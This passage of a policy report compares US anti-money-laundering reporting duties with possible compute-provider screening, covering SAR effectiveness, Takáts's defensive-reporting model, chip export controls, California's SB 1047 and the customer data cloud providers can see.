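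Investigators say they find the reports useful. GAO surveyed 5,257 investigators, analysts and prosecutors at six federal agencies, and about 57% answered. GAO estimated that 72% of staff who conducted investigations between 2015 and 2018 had used bank reports in them. The share was 59% among those who had started an investigation and 44% among those working on prosecutions. The figure for prosecutions may be too low, because investigators often pass on bank records they found through a suspicious activity report without mentioning the report.

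The survey measured the share of investigators who use reports, which can be high even if most reports are worthless, because a detective who finds one helpful SAR a year counts as a user. Estimates of the share of reports that anyone uses vary widely. FinCEN told GAO in 2019 that law enforcement had reviewed at least 60% of all SARs. But when the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks, surveyed banks for *Getting to Effectiveness*, it found that investigators followed up on a median of only 4%.

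In 2017 the banks in that survey reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed 640,000 SARs, according to American Action Forum's *Anti-Money Laundering Regulation*. So about one alert in 25 became a report, and at the median bank about one report in 25 led to a follow-up inquiry. That second figure understates how many reports were useful, because the banks could count only the inquiries that reached them. An agent might learn the name of a suspect's business partner from a SAR and never contact the bank. The 60% figure has the opposite fault, since an agent may open a report and learn nothing from it. The true share of useful SARs probably lies between 4% and 60%, a range too wide to be very helpful.

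Bank reports help US tax investigators much more often with cases that are already open than with finding new ones. In fiscal 2025, the main suspect appeared in at least one bank report in 88.6% of the cases opened by the Internal Revenue Service's criminal investigation arm, but only 11.7% of cases began with such a report. About nine in ten of those began with a suspicious activity report (SAR). The 88.6% figure needs some caution, because any business that handles a lot of cash will appear in cash reports whether or not it has done anything wrong.

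Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, used the gap to argue that investigators should instead get a warrant for the records they need. It divided the 5,957 FBI arrests linked to bank reports by the 28.7 million reports filed and got a success rate of 0.02%. That calculation is too harsh because it leaves out arrests by every other agency, and most of the reports it counts are routine cash reports that nobody expected to lead to an arrest. The argument about warrants is better, but an investigator has to know which bank to ask, and can find that out by searching a database of reports.

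The waste is well documented, at least for cash reports. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's portal to open only about 5.4% of the reports filed between 2014 and 2023. The Treasury set the $10,000 reporting threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. An adjusted threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023 and would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% a year.

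### Does it reduce crime?

The best-known estimate of results, and the bleakest, comes from Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020). In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), Pol estimates that authorities recover about $3 billion of the $3 trillion that criminals make each year, or 0.1%. Complying with the rules costs banks and other businesses about a hundred times what the authorities recover. Pol warns in the abstract, quoted in The Jolly Contrarian's *Anti-money laundering*, that the data are "poorly validated" and that the findings can't be definitive. Nobody knows how much criminals earn, but even if the $3 trillion estimate were ten times too high, the authorities would be recovering only 1%.

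A bigger problem is that money recovered is a poor measure of success. If the rules deterred every launderer, there would be nothing to seize. The rules can also hurt criminals without any seizure, by making laundering more expensive. Takáts cites estimates that professional launderers charge 5% to 15% of the sum laundered. A dealer who pays 10% to clean $1 million loses $100,000, whereas confiscation at Pol's rate would take $1,000 on average. Banks' duties don't explain the whole fee, because laundering is a crime and launderers would charge something anyway. But the difference does suggest that seizures are a small part of whatever effect the rules have.

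Mirko Nazzari and Peter Reuter reviewed the research on the global anti-money-laundering system and found no evidence that the laws had deterred laundering, according to Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025). They partly blamed the United States and other rich countries, which pressed poorer countries to adopt the rules but left out important parts at home. Some launderers may have moved elsewhere. University of Colorado Boulder (2026) describes research by the economist Alessandro Peri and co-authors on how international rules against laundering in one place can cause it to take hold in others, and in different forms.

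Hidden crime is difficult to measure, and governments have not tried very hard to do so. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that FinCEN gets little data from law enforcement agencies on how they use the reports or what difference the reports make to a case. FATF rates countries for effectiveness, but *Anti-money laundering effectiveness* argues that FATF's method often counts activities as outcomes. After half a century, it is fairly clear that bank reports help investigators build cases, but not whether they reduce laundering.

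### Crying wolf

Takáts, an economist then at Princeton, argued that banks file so many unneeded reports because of how the penalties work. A bank is fined if it fails to report a transaction that turns out to be laundering, but not if it reports an innocent customer, so it reports when in doubt.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. A bank handles 10,000 transactions, of which 100 are laundering. Monitoring costs $20 per transaction and correctly classifies 90% of both laundering and lawful transactions. It therefore flags 90 of the 100 laundering transactions, but also 990 of the 9,900 lawful ones. Of the 1,080 flagged transactions, 8.3% are laundering, compared with 0.11% (10 transactions) of the 8,920 unflagged ones.

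Each report costs the bank $100 in staff time. If it doesn't report a case of laundering, there is a 5% chance that the authorities find out anyway and fine it. The bank compares the cost of a report with the fine it can expect for silence. With a fine of $1 million, the sums are

flagged transaction: 8.3% × 5% × $1 million ≈ $4,170

unflagged transaction: 0.11% × 5% × $1 million ≈ $56.

A report costs the bank $100, which is worth paying for the flagged transaction but not for the unflagged one, so the bank reports exactly the cases it finds suspicious. If the fine doubles, the expected fine for an unflagged transaction rises to $112, more than the cost of a report, so the bank reports all 10,000.

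The government can see whether the bank reported a transaction, but not what the bank's monitoring found. Suppose investigators have time to look into 540 transactions and choose them at random from those reported, or from all transactions if none are reported.

| Fine for silence | What the bank does | Reports | Laundering that investigators find |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | Doesn't monitor, because the fine costs less | 0 | About 5 cases |
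| $1 million | Reports flagged transactions | 1,080 | 45 cases |
| $2 million | Reports everything | 10,000 | About 5 cases |

With the highest fine, the bank spends over a million dollars on monitoring and paperwork, but there are no more prosecutions than with the lowest. The example fixes the number of investigations. In Takáts's model, the government chooses how hard to investigate, but the result is the same. Reports are useful only because the bank does not report most transactions.

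Oddly, the model implies that the fine should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. If the government thinks the harm has grown, it will investigate harder. Raising the chance of discovery from 5% to 10% has the same effect on the bank as doubling the fine, and can also lead it to report everything. Takáts thought the PATRIOT Act had made the mistake of raising fines instead.

Takáts proposed three remedies:

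- Lower the fines, but not to zero, because the bank would then stop monitoring.
- Promise banks with a good reporting record that they won't face fines for a set period.
- Charge a fee for each report. In the example, a fee of $50 would raise the cost of a report to $150, and a bank facing the $2 million fine would go back to reporting only flagged transactions. The government could return the money to the banks as a group, since the fee only has to make each extra report expensive.

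Evidence from US banks fits this model. Takáts found that fines rose about sixfold between 1996 and 2001 and that the number of reports grew at an increasing rate, while prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005 FinCEN complained that banks were filing reports "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious". However, Takáts compares trends over only a few years, and prosecutors may have had other priorities, particularly after 2001.

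The evidence from Italy is better, and more mixed. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks inspected in 2012 or 2013 with similar banks that weren't. The inspected banks later filed about 18% more reports. Italy's financial intelligence unit grades each report for risk, and high-risk reports grew about as much as low-risk ones, which suggests that the extra reports weren't mostly junk. Most of the effect came from inspections that led to some action, such as a letter of reprimand or a fine.

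dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?*, came to a less cheerful view of the same country. They studied the years after 2009, when Italy told banks to rely less on fixed criteria and more on their own judgement of risk. They concluded that false alarms had probably increased, while banks missed fewer real cases. The missed cases are an inference from their model, since nobody can count them directly.

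These results can both be right, because in Takáts's model pressure improves reporting until the fine gets too high, and a letter of reprimand is much milder than the fines US banks fear. An earlier comparison by Brigitte Unger and Frans van Waarden is consistent with this. When the Netherlands and the United States gave banks more room for judgement, the quality of reports improved in the Netherlands, where supervisors relied on teaching banks what to look for. In the United States, which relied on harsh penalties, only the number of reports rose.

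The model's weakest assumption is that all reports look alike to the government. A SAR includes a written account of what the bank saw, and the FBI told GAO that it searches every report by computer. Good software can find the 90 launderers among 10,000 reports if the bank has explained its suspicions. Defensive reports then do less damage, but they still put thousands of innocent customers in a police database.

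### What the reforms of 2025 and 2026 change

US officials now largely accept the complaint about volume. In October 2025, FinCEN and the banking regulators told banks that they need not file a SAR just because a customer's cash deposits fall near the $10,000 limit. They also said that banks need not conduct a separate review after each SAR to see whether the activity has continued, or document their reasons for not filing. The last change matters because having to justify every decision not to file can make filing the easier option, which is the opposite of the effect of Takáts's reporting fee. It is too early to tell whether the guidance has reduced defensive reporting. FinCEN's latest fiscal-year count ends just before the guidance was issued, and the calendar-year total from Forvis Mazars covers less than three months after it.

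The government has also given up a source of information about who owns US companies. Under a law passed with the 2020 reforms, most of these companies were due to report their beneficial owners to a FinCEN register. In March 2025, FinCEN exempted all companies formed in the United States, saying the burden on ordinary businesses was too great. Banks must still ask business customers who owns them, but they have no national register to check the answers against. A compute provider would have the same difficulty verifying who owns a US start-up.

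In April 2026, FinCEN credited its deregulation with $10 billion in savings, according to Sidley's *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities* (2026). Savings to business are easier to measure than the effect on law enforcement. Without better data on how investigators use banks' reports, nobody can tell what the country gave up in return. FinCEN has also proposed a rule to fully implement a programme that pays whistleblowers who expose violations, which implies that inspectors don't always find out when a bank has failed to file a report.

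The European Union has been adding to its anti-money-laundering system while the United States trims its own. The EU's earlier rules left supervision to national authorities, and launderers could seek out the weakest. A new Anti-Money Laundering Authority in Frankfurt started work in July 2025 and took over the European Banking Authority's related tasks at the beginning of 2026. It also coordinates the national financial intelligence units. One set of rules will apply directly in all member states from July 2027, and the new authority will itself supervise about 40 of the riskiest financial firms from 2028. The EU sees uneven supervision as the main failing, while the American complaint is about paperwork. Both could be right, but fixing the first problem could worsen the second, because Takáts would expect a strong central supervisor with large fines to prompt more defensive reports.

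### How compute providers differ from banks

The first steps of banks' anti-money-laundering work would transfer to compute providers better than the later ones. A provider could copy the identity and ownership checks almost unchanged, and Egan and Heim point out that its corporate customers will already have given the same information to their own banks. Interconnected, a technology blog, adds that the large cloud providers serve many banks and so have experience with strict compliance rules.

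| | Banks in the United States | Compute providers |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | More than 4,000 banks, among about 335,000 firms and others that file reports | A few large clouds and some smaller specialists |
| Relevant customers | Anyone with an account | Those above a compute threshold, which only a handful of models reached in 2023 |
| What the firm sees | Who paid whom, how much and when | Chips, hours and how the chips are networked |
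| The wrong | Laundering, a federal crime since 1986 | A breach of a testing or notification rule, where one exists |
| Who reads the reports | FinCEN and hundreds of agencies with search access | No dedicated body |

The biggest advantage of applying such duties to cloud providers is that they would file few reports. Over-reporting does harm because no government can investigate 4.8 million reports. If only 50 customers in the country exceed the threshold, officials can read a report on each one and call with questions. They could also tell each provider what became of its reports, which FinCEN can't do with the data it has. The advantage would disappear if the rules required a report on each unusual job, since a single developer may run thousands of jobs.

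It would shrink, too, if the threshold stayed fixed while computing got cheaper. Inflation took decades to erode most of the value of the $10,000 cash limit. When Egan and Heim wrote in 2023, the compute used to train leading models was doubling every six to twelve months. At that pace, a developer whose largest model uses an eighth of the threshold would reach it in 18 months to three years. Regulators can tie a cash limit to inflation, but there is no similar index for compute. More efficient training methods also let developers build a given model with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

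Banks are also better placed than cloud providers to recognise suspicious behaviour, because they see millions of customers and courts have convicted enough launderers for the usual methods to be known. A cloud provider has few frontier customers and hardly any confirmed breaches of AI safety rules to learn from, so its software would have little basis for telling a suspicious training run from a normal one. Vague wording works tolerably for banks because they know which crime they are looking for, but a provider told to report "suspicious" training would have to guess what the regulator is worried about, and its safest option would be to report everything.

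The cash report, for all its faults, is therefore probably a better model for AI safety than the SAR. The law would list a few facts that a provider must report, such as a customer passing the threshold or a single job running on more than a set number of chips. Takáts's argument about fines applies much less to these reports, because an inspector can check afterwards whether the customer passed the threshold and whether the provider reported it. Heavy fines for missing a report wouldn't push an honest provider into reporting customers below the threshold. The law could also keep suspicion-based reports, with low penalties and legal protection for those who file in good faith.

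A reporting system needs staff to read the reports. FinCEN had a 2024 budget of $229 million and about 350 staff, according to Egan and Heim, and it passes most of its material to police forces that already know how to investigate fraud. Egan and Heim wanted the US Commerce Department to build similar capacity for compute. An office that reads reports on 50 customers could be far smaller, but it would need engineers who can tell whether a developer's explanation of a training run makes sense. If fines for failing to report start before that office exists, providers will learn to file reports just to have them on record, as US banks did.

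A developer could also evade oversight by splitting a training run between providers so that none of them sees the total, much as the car importer split its cash deposits. To counter this in banking, US law lets banks share information about suspected laundering with each other, and more than 65,000 SARs in fiscal 2025 referred to such sharing. It also lets investigators, through FinCEN, ask all banks at once whether they have dealt with a named suspect. FinCEN sent 1,065 of these requests in fiscal 2025, covering 6,883 people and companies, and got 64,259 matches from a network of almost 14,000 institutions. A compute regulator could use the same kind of request to add up one developer's usage, and it would have only a few firms to ask.

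## Which screening duties has the law already placed on chip firms and cloud providers?

No law in the United States or the European Union appears to require a compute provider to check whether its customers obey AI safety rules. The main screening duties in force in December 2026 come from US export controls. They are meant to keep advanced chips, and lately the use of those chips, away from China and a few other countries. California's legislature has come closest to creating a screening duty aimed at AI safety, with a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

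| Regime | Who screens whom | Trigger | Main duty | Maximum civil fine | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cloud identification plan (draft rule, 2024) | US cloud providers and their resellers screen foreign customers | Opening an account, or training a large model | Identify the customer and report the training | About $370,000 or twice the deal's value | Never in force |
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Operators of very large clusters screen all customers | Renting enough compute to train a model the bill covers | Identify the customer, ask its purpose, keep records, be able to shut it down | $50,000, then $100,000 for each repeat | Vetoed |
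| Foundry due diligence rule (2025) | Chip factories and packaging firms screen chip designers | Making an advanced logic chip | Treat it as a restricted AI chip unless it passes a test | $374,474 or twice the deal's value | In force, tightened in November 2026 |
| Licence policy for China (January 2026) | Chinese buyers screen remote users | Buying certain AI chips under licence | Keep out unauthorised users | Same | In force |
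| Section 744.24 (November 2026) | Chip sellers and overseas data centres screen Chinese and some other customers | Access to roughly 760 H100s or more | Get a licence or refuse | Same | In force |

Where the table gives two amounts, the higher one applies. An illegal $25 million shipment of chips could therefore bring a fine of up to $50 million, twice the deal's value, rather than $374,474 per violation (a figure from Compute Law Blog). People who wilfully break export rules can also go to prison.

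### The plan to identify foreign cloud customers

President Trump issued Executive Order 13984 in 2021, on his last full day in office. It called for identity checks on cloud customers, but only foreign ones. Hackers linked to Russia had recently broken into US government networks, partly by hijacking cloud services that Microsoft managed. Work on the rules stalled early in the Biden administration after industry objected, according to *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024). President Biden revived the work in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110, under which cloud providers would also have to tell the government when a foreigner used their servers to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

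In January 2024, the Commerce Department published a draft rule that would require cloud providers to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, telephone number and internet addresses, and to identify the account's real owner. Providers would also have to make their resellers do the same. The draft set no minimum size, so it would cover a foreigner renting one small server. Providers can't tell which customers are foreign without asking, so in practice they would have to ask Americans some questions too.

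The duty to report training was much narrower, because the executive order set a provisional threshold of 10^26 operations, which few models had reached. The report would cover how much compute the customer expected to use, when training would start and finish, what the model was, and how well the customer protected it from theft. If Commerce thought a customer was a hostile hacker, or came from a country known for harbouring them, it could order the provider to close the account or refuse to open one.

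Allison and Triolo doubted that providers could supply all of this. A cloud firm knows its customer's billing address and can see heavy use of its chips, but it has no obvious way of knowing how the customer tests its models or whether the customer has suffered a security breach. On those items the provider could only repeat what the customer told it, so a regulator would not get the second source of information that makes compute providers attractive.

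Commerce planned to finish the rule by the end of 2024 but did not. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports. The 2021 order still supports the identity checks, but Commerce appears never to have issued a final rule under it.

Even a finished rule would have been of limited use to a safety regulator, because both cloud duties relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1970s law that lets a president restrict dealings in which foreigners have an interest. The act gives the government no power over an American start-up renting chips from an American cloud. A separate section of Executive Order 14110 did cover domestic companies. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a law about industrial supplies for national defence, and required owners of very large computing clusters to report the clusters' location and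 computing power. They did not have to report anything about their customers, and the requirement ended with the rest of the order.

Foreign governments had their own objections. A group of French experts warned President Macron that the plan threatened privacy and trade secrets and could strengthen American dominance. Allison and Triolo suggested instead that developers report large training runs to their own governments, and that cloud providers only confirm that the developers have done so. The provider would then be what Heim and colleagues call a verifier. This looks like a better design for AI safety than the draft rule, because the customer's own regulator gets the information and the provider only has to confirm something it can check.

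### California's vetoed bill

California's SB 1047 mostly concerned developers, who would have had to write and follow safety plans for their largest models. Its section 22604 dealt with anyone who operated a "computing cluster", meaning machines joined by very fast networking with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second. The definition came almost word for word from Executive Order 14110. The duties applied when a customer used enough compute to train a "covered model", which at first meant one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. For each such customer, domestic or foreign, the operator had to:

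- establish the customer's identity, business purpose, means of payment and contact details;
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model, and repeat the check before each later use on that scale;
- log the internet addresses and times of access;
- keep records of all this for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request;
- be able to shut down promptly everything the customer was running.

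An operator that broke these rules faced a fine of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, with a maximum of $10 million for a related series of violations. By comparison, the rules covered a customer's training run only if it cost more than $100 million.

As written, this is close to what Egan and Heim proposed, but it has two gaps. First, the bill required an operator to be able to shut a customer down but set no conditions for using that power. The operator also had no duty to ask whether the customer had written the safety plan that the same bill required, or to refuse a customer that hadn't. The attorney general would have had good records to consult after something went wrong. Until then, the operator only had to keep records and be able to cut customers off, which hardly made it a gatekeeper in Kraakman's sense.

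The other gap is in the numbers. Take the start-up that rents 30,000 chips, each able to do 10^15 operations a second. Its theoretical capacity is

30,000 × 10^15 = 3 × 10^19 operations a second,

which is under a third of the bill's threshold for a cluster. Yet it would pass 10^26 operations in a little over three months. If those were the only chips in the data centre, the operator might have had no duty to screen anyone. "Might" is necessary because the bill didn't say how long the numbers in each operation should be, and the same chips can do up to four times as many operations a second on shorter ones. The test of having "enough" compute also had no time limit, although almost any cluster can reach 10^26 operations eventually. Someone drafting a new version would do better to count the operations a customer buys over a stated period, such as a year.

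Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, mainly because it singled out models by size and cost regardless of their use. The veto also ended the bill's clause on computing clusters, though that clause wasn't his stated reason. SB 53, written by the same senator and in force since January 2026, covers developers but not their suppliers.

### Factories that must vet chip designers

Export controls cover a longer supply chain. In 2024 analysts found a chip made by TSMC inside a Huawei AI processor, although US rules had cut Huawei off from TSMC years earlier. TSMC had apparently made the chip for another customer. A company that can't order chips in its own name can have someone else submit the design, and the factory may not realise who the chips are for.

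BIS responded with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which reversed the burden of proof. The factory must presume that any advanced logic chip it makes is a restricted AI chip for data centres, and it needs a licence to send the chip to many destinations unless it can overcome that presumption. BIS (2026) lists three ways to do so. The chip's designer may be on a list of companies that BIS has approved. The designer may instead count as "authorised" by meeting certain criteria, which include giving the factory information about itself to pass to BIS. Finally, an approved packaging company may vouch for the chip, chiefly by confirming that it has too few transistors to be a powerful AI processor. The limit was at first 30 billion transistors, compared with the 80 billion in an H100.

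The third route deserves a safety regulator's attention because a packaging company can estimate the number of transistors from the product itself, without guessing what anyone intends to do with it. Banks' cash reports have the same advantage over their reports of suspicious activity. The other two routes depend on who the designer is, which a front company can lie about.

In November 2026, BIS narrowed these routes for designers that are based in certain countries or have parent companies there. The rule still does little for AI safety, because when Google orders chips of its own design, the factory only has to confirm that the customer is Google.

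### From selling chips to renting them

Egan and Heim wanted to close a long-standing gap between buying chips and renting them. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS issued an opinion in January 2009 that renting out computing power is not an export. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014.

BIS worked around this position before confronting it. Since November 2023, it has required licences for sales of advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the company itself is. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that this requirement stayed in force when BIS stopped enforcing other rules in 2025. BIS also warned that renting chips to certain restricted users could require a licence, for example if the supplier knew that the customer would train models for military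 intelligence.

In January 2026 the US government let some chips into China under licence. The policy in the Federal Register (2026) requires the buyer to run "rigorous" know-your-customer checks so that unauthorised parties can't use the chips remotely. It also requires applicants to list remote users with ties to eight named jurisdictions. A Chinese company that buys these chips therefore has to screen the people who log in to them, while an American cloud provider renting the same chips to an American developer has no comparable duty.

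BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, finally dealt with renting in general. It regulates the chips that the data centre needs and still doesn't treat renting as an export. The new section 744.24 contains the licence requirement described earlier, which covers chips that the seller knows will supply a significant amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or parents in China, Macau or another embargoed country.

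The licence requirement for chips can also apply to renting them out after delivery, because export law counts a change in how someone uses an item abroad as a "transfer", even if nobody moves it. When an overseas data centre starts renting above the threshold to a Chinese company, it has legally transferred the chips, and the data centre's owner or operator needs the licence. If the duty ended at delivery, the data centre could easily avoid it by signing its Chinese customer a month later.

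A sale inside the United States isn't an export or a transfer of this kind, so a Chinese company renting chips in Virginia seems to fall outside section 744.24. The abandoned cloud identification plan would have covered such a customer.

### How much computing is 12 million?

The threshold for a "significant" amount is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. To find a chip's TPP, multiply the trillions of operations it can do each second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The multiplication makes different settings comparable, because a chip can usually do about twice as many operations when the numbers are half as long. For an H100 working on 16-bit numbers,

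989 trillion operations a second × 16 bits ≈ 15,800 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

Reaching the threshold takes only about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, or fewer than 100 chips from the following Rubin generation. BIS published a less strict rule in January 2025. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*, that rule would have let a buyer receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, on the grounds that this amount was too small to threaten national security.

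The threshold is also tiny by the standards of AI safety proposals. Dividing 12,000,000 TPP by 16 bits gives 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second. If the customer gets 40% of that in practice,

7.5 × 10^17 × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10^22 operations a day,

and it would need more than ten years to reach 10^26. The start-up with 30,000 chips would be at about 40 times the threshold. A low limit makes sense if the aim is to deny a rival any useful amount of computing. Applied to every domestic customer, it would bring in a great many companies that have never come near the frontier, and the regulator would lose the main advantage it has over FinCEN, which is a short list.

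### What a seller has to know

Suppose a Norwegian data centre orders 5,000 H100s and tells the seller that it will rent 500 of them to a company in Singapore. If that company's ultimate parent is in Beijing, the customer counts as Chinese. But 500 H100s provide about 7.9 million TPP, so the new section doesn't require a licence. Now suppose the customer wants 500 more at a Swedish site. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule adds up "linked" data centres, which share resources and balance work as a single whole. If the two sites are linked, they would together provide nearly 16 million TPP, and the operator would need a licence.

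The linking test makes sense for training, because thousands of chips can work efficiently on one model only if fast connections join them. It works less well for running a finished model. A company can serve its users from twenty unconnected data centres with 700 H100s each, 14,000 in all, and stay below the threshold at every site. BIS says it is concerned about both training and running models, so this may become the obvious way to avoid the rule.

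The seller in Norway's case is responsible for what it knows at the time of the sale. Export regulations define knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, and the government may infer that awareness if a firm ignores facts it has or deliberately avoids finding out. This rule solves, at least in principle, the problem that Prodigy faced, since a seller gains nothing by staying ignorant. It is also much stricter than the standard in Cox v. Sony, because a chip seller that knows about the Chinese tenant and ships without a licence has broken the law.

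BIS also expects data centres, chip exporters and foreign factories to do "robust" checks on their customers, including for any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. These checks go further than the licence test, which depends only on headquarters. A Singaporean company with a Chinese minority investor wouldn't need a licence on that ground alone, but the seller would be expected to notice the investor and ask who really runs the company. It is unclear how many questions are enough, and firms will probably ask too many or refuse such customers altogether. Within a day of the announcement, Morales (2026) reported in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* that Nvidia had told its customers they might face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients.

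The November rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks videos or products to show each user, so a Chinese social media company can rent far more than 760 H100s for recommendations. To rely on the exemption, a data centre has to know what its customer is running as well as who the customer is. It can't tell from the type of chip alone, because a large recommender system uses much the same chips as a language model. This exemption is the part of the November rule closest to what a safety regulator would ask of a provider.

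Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they carry on without one, they "face future export restrictions". For an operator in Malaysia or Norway, losing access to the next generation of chips may matter more than an American fine, which it could be slow to pay. The deadline is a sharp change of tone from 31 May, when BIS (2026) issued guidance telling genuine data-centre operators that they needn't stop using the chips they had. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's current claims about the legality of those earlier arrangements open to challenge.

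The November rule also requires a licence for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final customer is. BIS thinks smugglers are more likely to divert chips from these five countries. Companies with American parents are exempt if the seller reports the shipments. BIS issued the rule as an "interim final" rule, which let it skip the usual consultation (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Comments are open until 19 January 2027, and the threshold could still change.

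### Approved data centres, and a rule about training

BIS has also offered faster access to chips in return for information. In October 2024 it opened a programme that let approved data centres abroad import advanced chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that applicants might have to give BIS detailed information about their customers and security. Joining was voluntary, so an operator that did not want to share this information could apply for ordinary licences instead.

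The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, reproduced on the trade-regulation website CustomsMobile, then barred approved operators from training certain advanced AI models without permission for customers headquartered outside a list of favoured countries. No other federal rule has matched this condition. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations whose developers kept the weights private. Operators could still adapt such a model if this took no more than 25% of the operations used in its original training, and they could rent out chips to run finished models.

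To obey this condition, an operator would have needed to know whether its customer was training a model or only running one, how many operations the job took, and whether the customer had started from scratch. A safety regulator would want nearly the same facts. Nobody found out whether operators could establish them, because the government announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the Diffusion Rule, and the November 2026 rule repealed the category of models the condition depended on.

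### Bills before Congress

Two bills would go further than BIS has. The Remote Access Security Act would add remote use to the export-control statute, so that BIS could require a licence for renting out access to chips instead of having to regulate the service through its controls on the chips. The House of Representatives passed it by a wide margin in January 2026. The Chip Security Act would require chip firms to export their products with a built-in way to check a chip's location, and to tell BIS if they learn that someone has diverted one. Chip firms would then keep some of the oversight they now lose when they sell a chip.

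Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026. Morales mentions a bill that was still pending in the Senate on 17 November. The first bill would give section 744.24 a firmer legal basis and could close the gap for Chinese customers in US data centres. Neither bill would give BIS authority over an American developer that skips a safety test in the United States.

### Laws that leave the supplier out

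The newer AI safety laws put their duties on developers. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model passes 10^25 training operations, and must assess the model's risks and protect it from theft. The cloud provider that hosts the training has no duty to notify anyone. The Act also requires companies that supply tools or services for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to agree in writing to give the system's maker the information it needs. A cloud provider might fall under that clause, but its duty would be to help its customer comply. European cybersecurity law requires cloud firms to secure their own systems and report serious attacks on them, a role closer to what Heim and colleagues call a securer.

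Under both California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, a company can break the law using rented chips without its cloud provider also breaking it.

China is harder to classify. Its generative AI rules, in force since 2023, apply to companies that offer such services to the public, and the authorities review many of those services before release. Its cybersecurity law requires network operators to verify users' real identities for several kinds of service, and Chinese cloud firms routinely ask customers to identify themselves. Chinese providers may therefore already know more about who their customers are than American providers do. But these identity checks are meant to serve public security and control online content, and none seems to depend on the size of the model a customer trains.

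### What a safety regulator could take from this

A safety regulator could take over the identity checks almost unchanged. By February 2027, chip sellers and any overseas data centre that might have Chinese customers will need staff who can trace a company to its ultimate parent and keep the evidence. Extending those checks to large domestic customers would cost much less than starting from scratch. The regulator could also borrow the linking rule for data centres and the broad definition of knowledge, but it would want a much higher threshold that counts operations over time.

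Export law covers items that leave the country or change use abroad, and emergency powers cover dealings with foreigners. Officials have interpreted both very broadly, but AI safety laws are mostly about American developers that use American data centres. Only a new statute could require chip and cloud suppliers to screen those developers, and SB 1047 is the only such bill to have reached a governor.

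The information would also have to reach the right office. BIS has said that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November rule, and the stated dangers are foreign weapons programmes, spying and cyberattacks. John Moolenaar, chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) as a way to protect America's lead in the AI race. Officials with that aim have little reason to ask whether an American laboratory has tested its model, and some reason to prefer that nobody slow the laboratory down. For the same records to serve AI safety, the law will need to name a different office to receive them.

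## What can these firms see of a customer's work, and what can they stop?

A law can order a cloud provider to report undeclared training runs, but the provider can only report what it can observe. Providers know very accurately how much computing a customer buys, and they can often work out what kind of job the customer is running. They know almost nothing about what the finished model can do, although dangerous abilities are the main reason for AI safety rules.

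### Five layers of data

Heim and colleagues sorted the information a provider might hold into five layers, using privacy policies and conversations with providers. In the table, a node is a single computer, usually with several AI chips.

| Layer | Examples | Does the provider already collect it? | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, billing address, card details, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
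| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours rented | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Cluster | Power use, traffic between nodes | Yes | Partly, probably by slowing the job |
| Node | How busy each chip's processor and memory are | Some providers do | Partly, probably by slowing the job |
| Code and data | Software, training data, settings | No | Providers normally can't look |

Billing records are the hardest for a customer to fake. The provider assigns the chips, so a customer can't use 30,000 of them and appear to use 3,000. But the records only show what the customer could have done with the chips, since it may have left half of them idle or used them for a hundred small jobs.

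Names are much easier to fake. A customer can route its traffic through another country, and a well-funded one can set up a company just to rent chips. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers use the closer checks banks make on risky clients, which can include paying for an intelligence report on the owners. A provider could do that for 50 very large customers, but not for everyone with an account.

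Heim and colleagues interviewed six providers and found that firms often already collect readings from clusters and nodes to understand their customers' jobs and improve the service. Customers can't edit these readings, but they decide what the chips do, so they can make the readings misleading, for example by adding pauses to a job.

Providers promise not to look at customers' code and data unless they need to do so to keep the service working properly or to comply with the law. Heim and colleagues thought a rule requiring providers to look would be unacceptable.

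### What a chip firm knows after a sale

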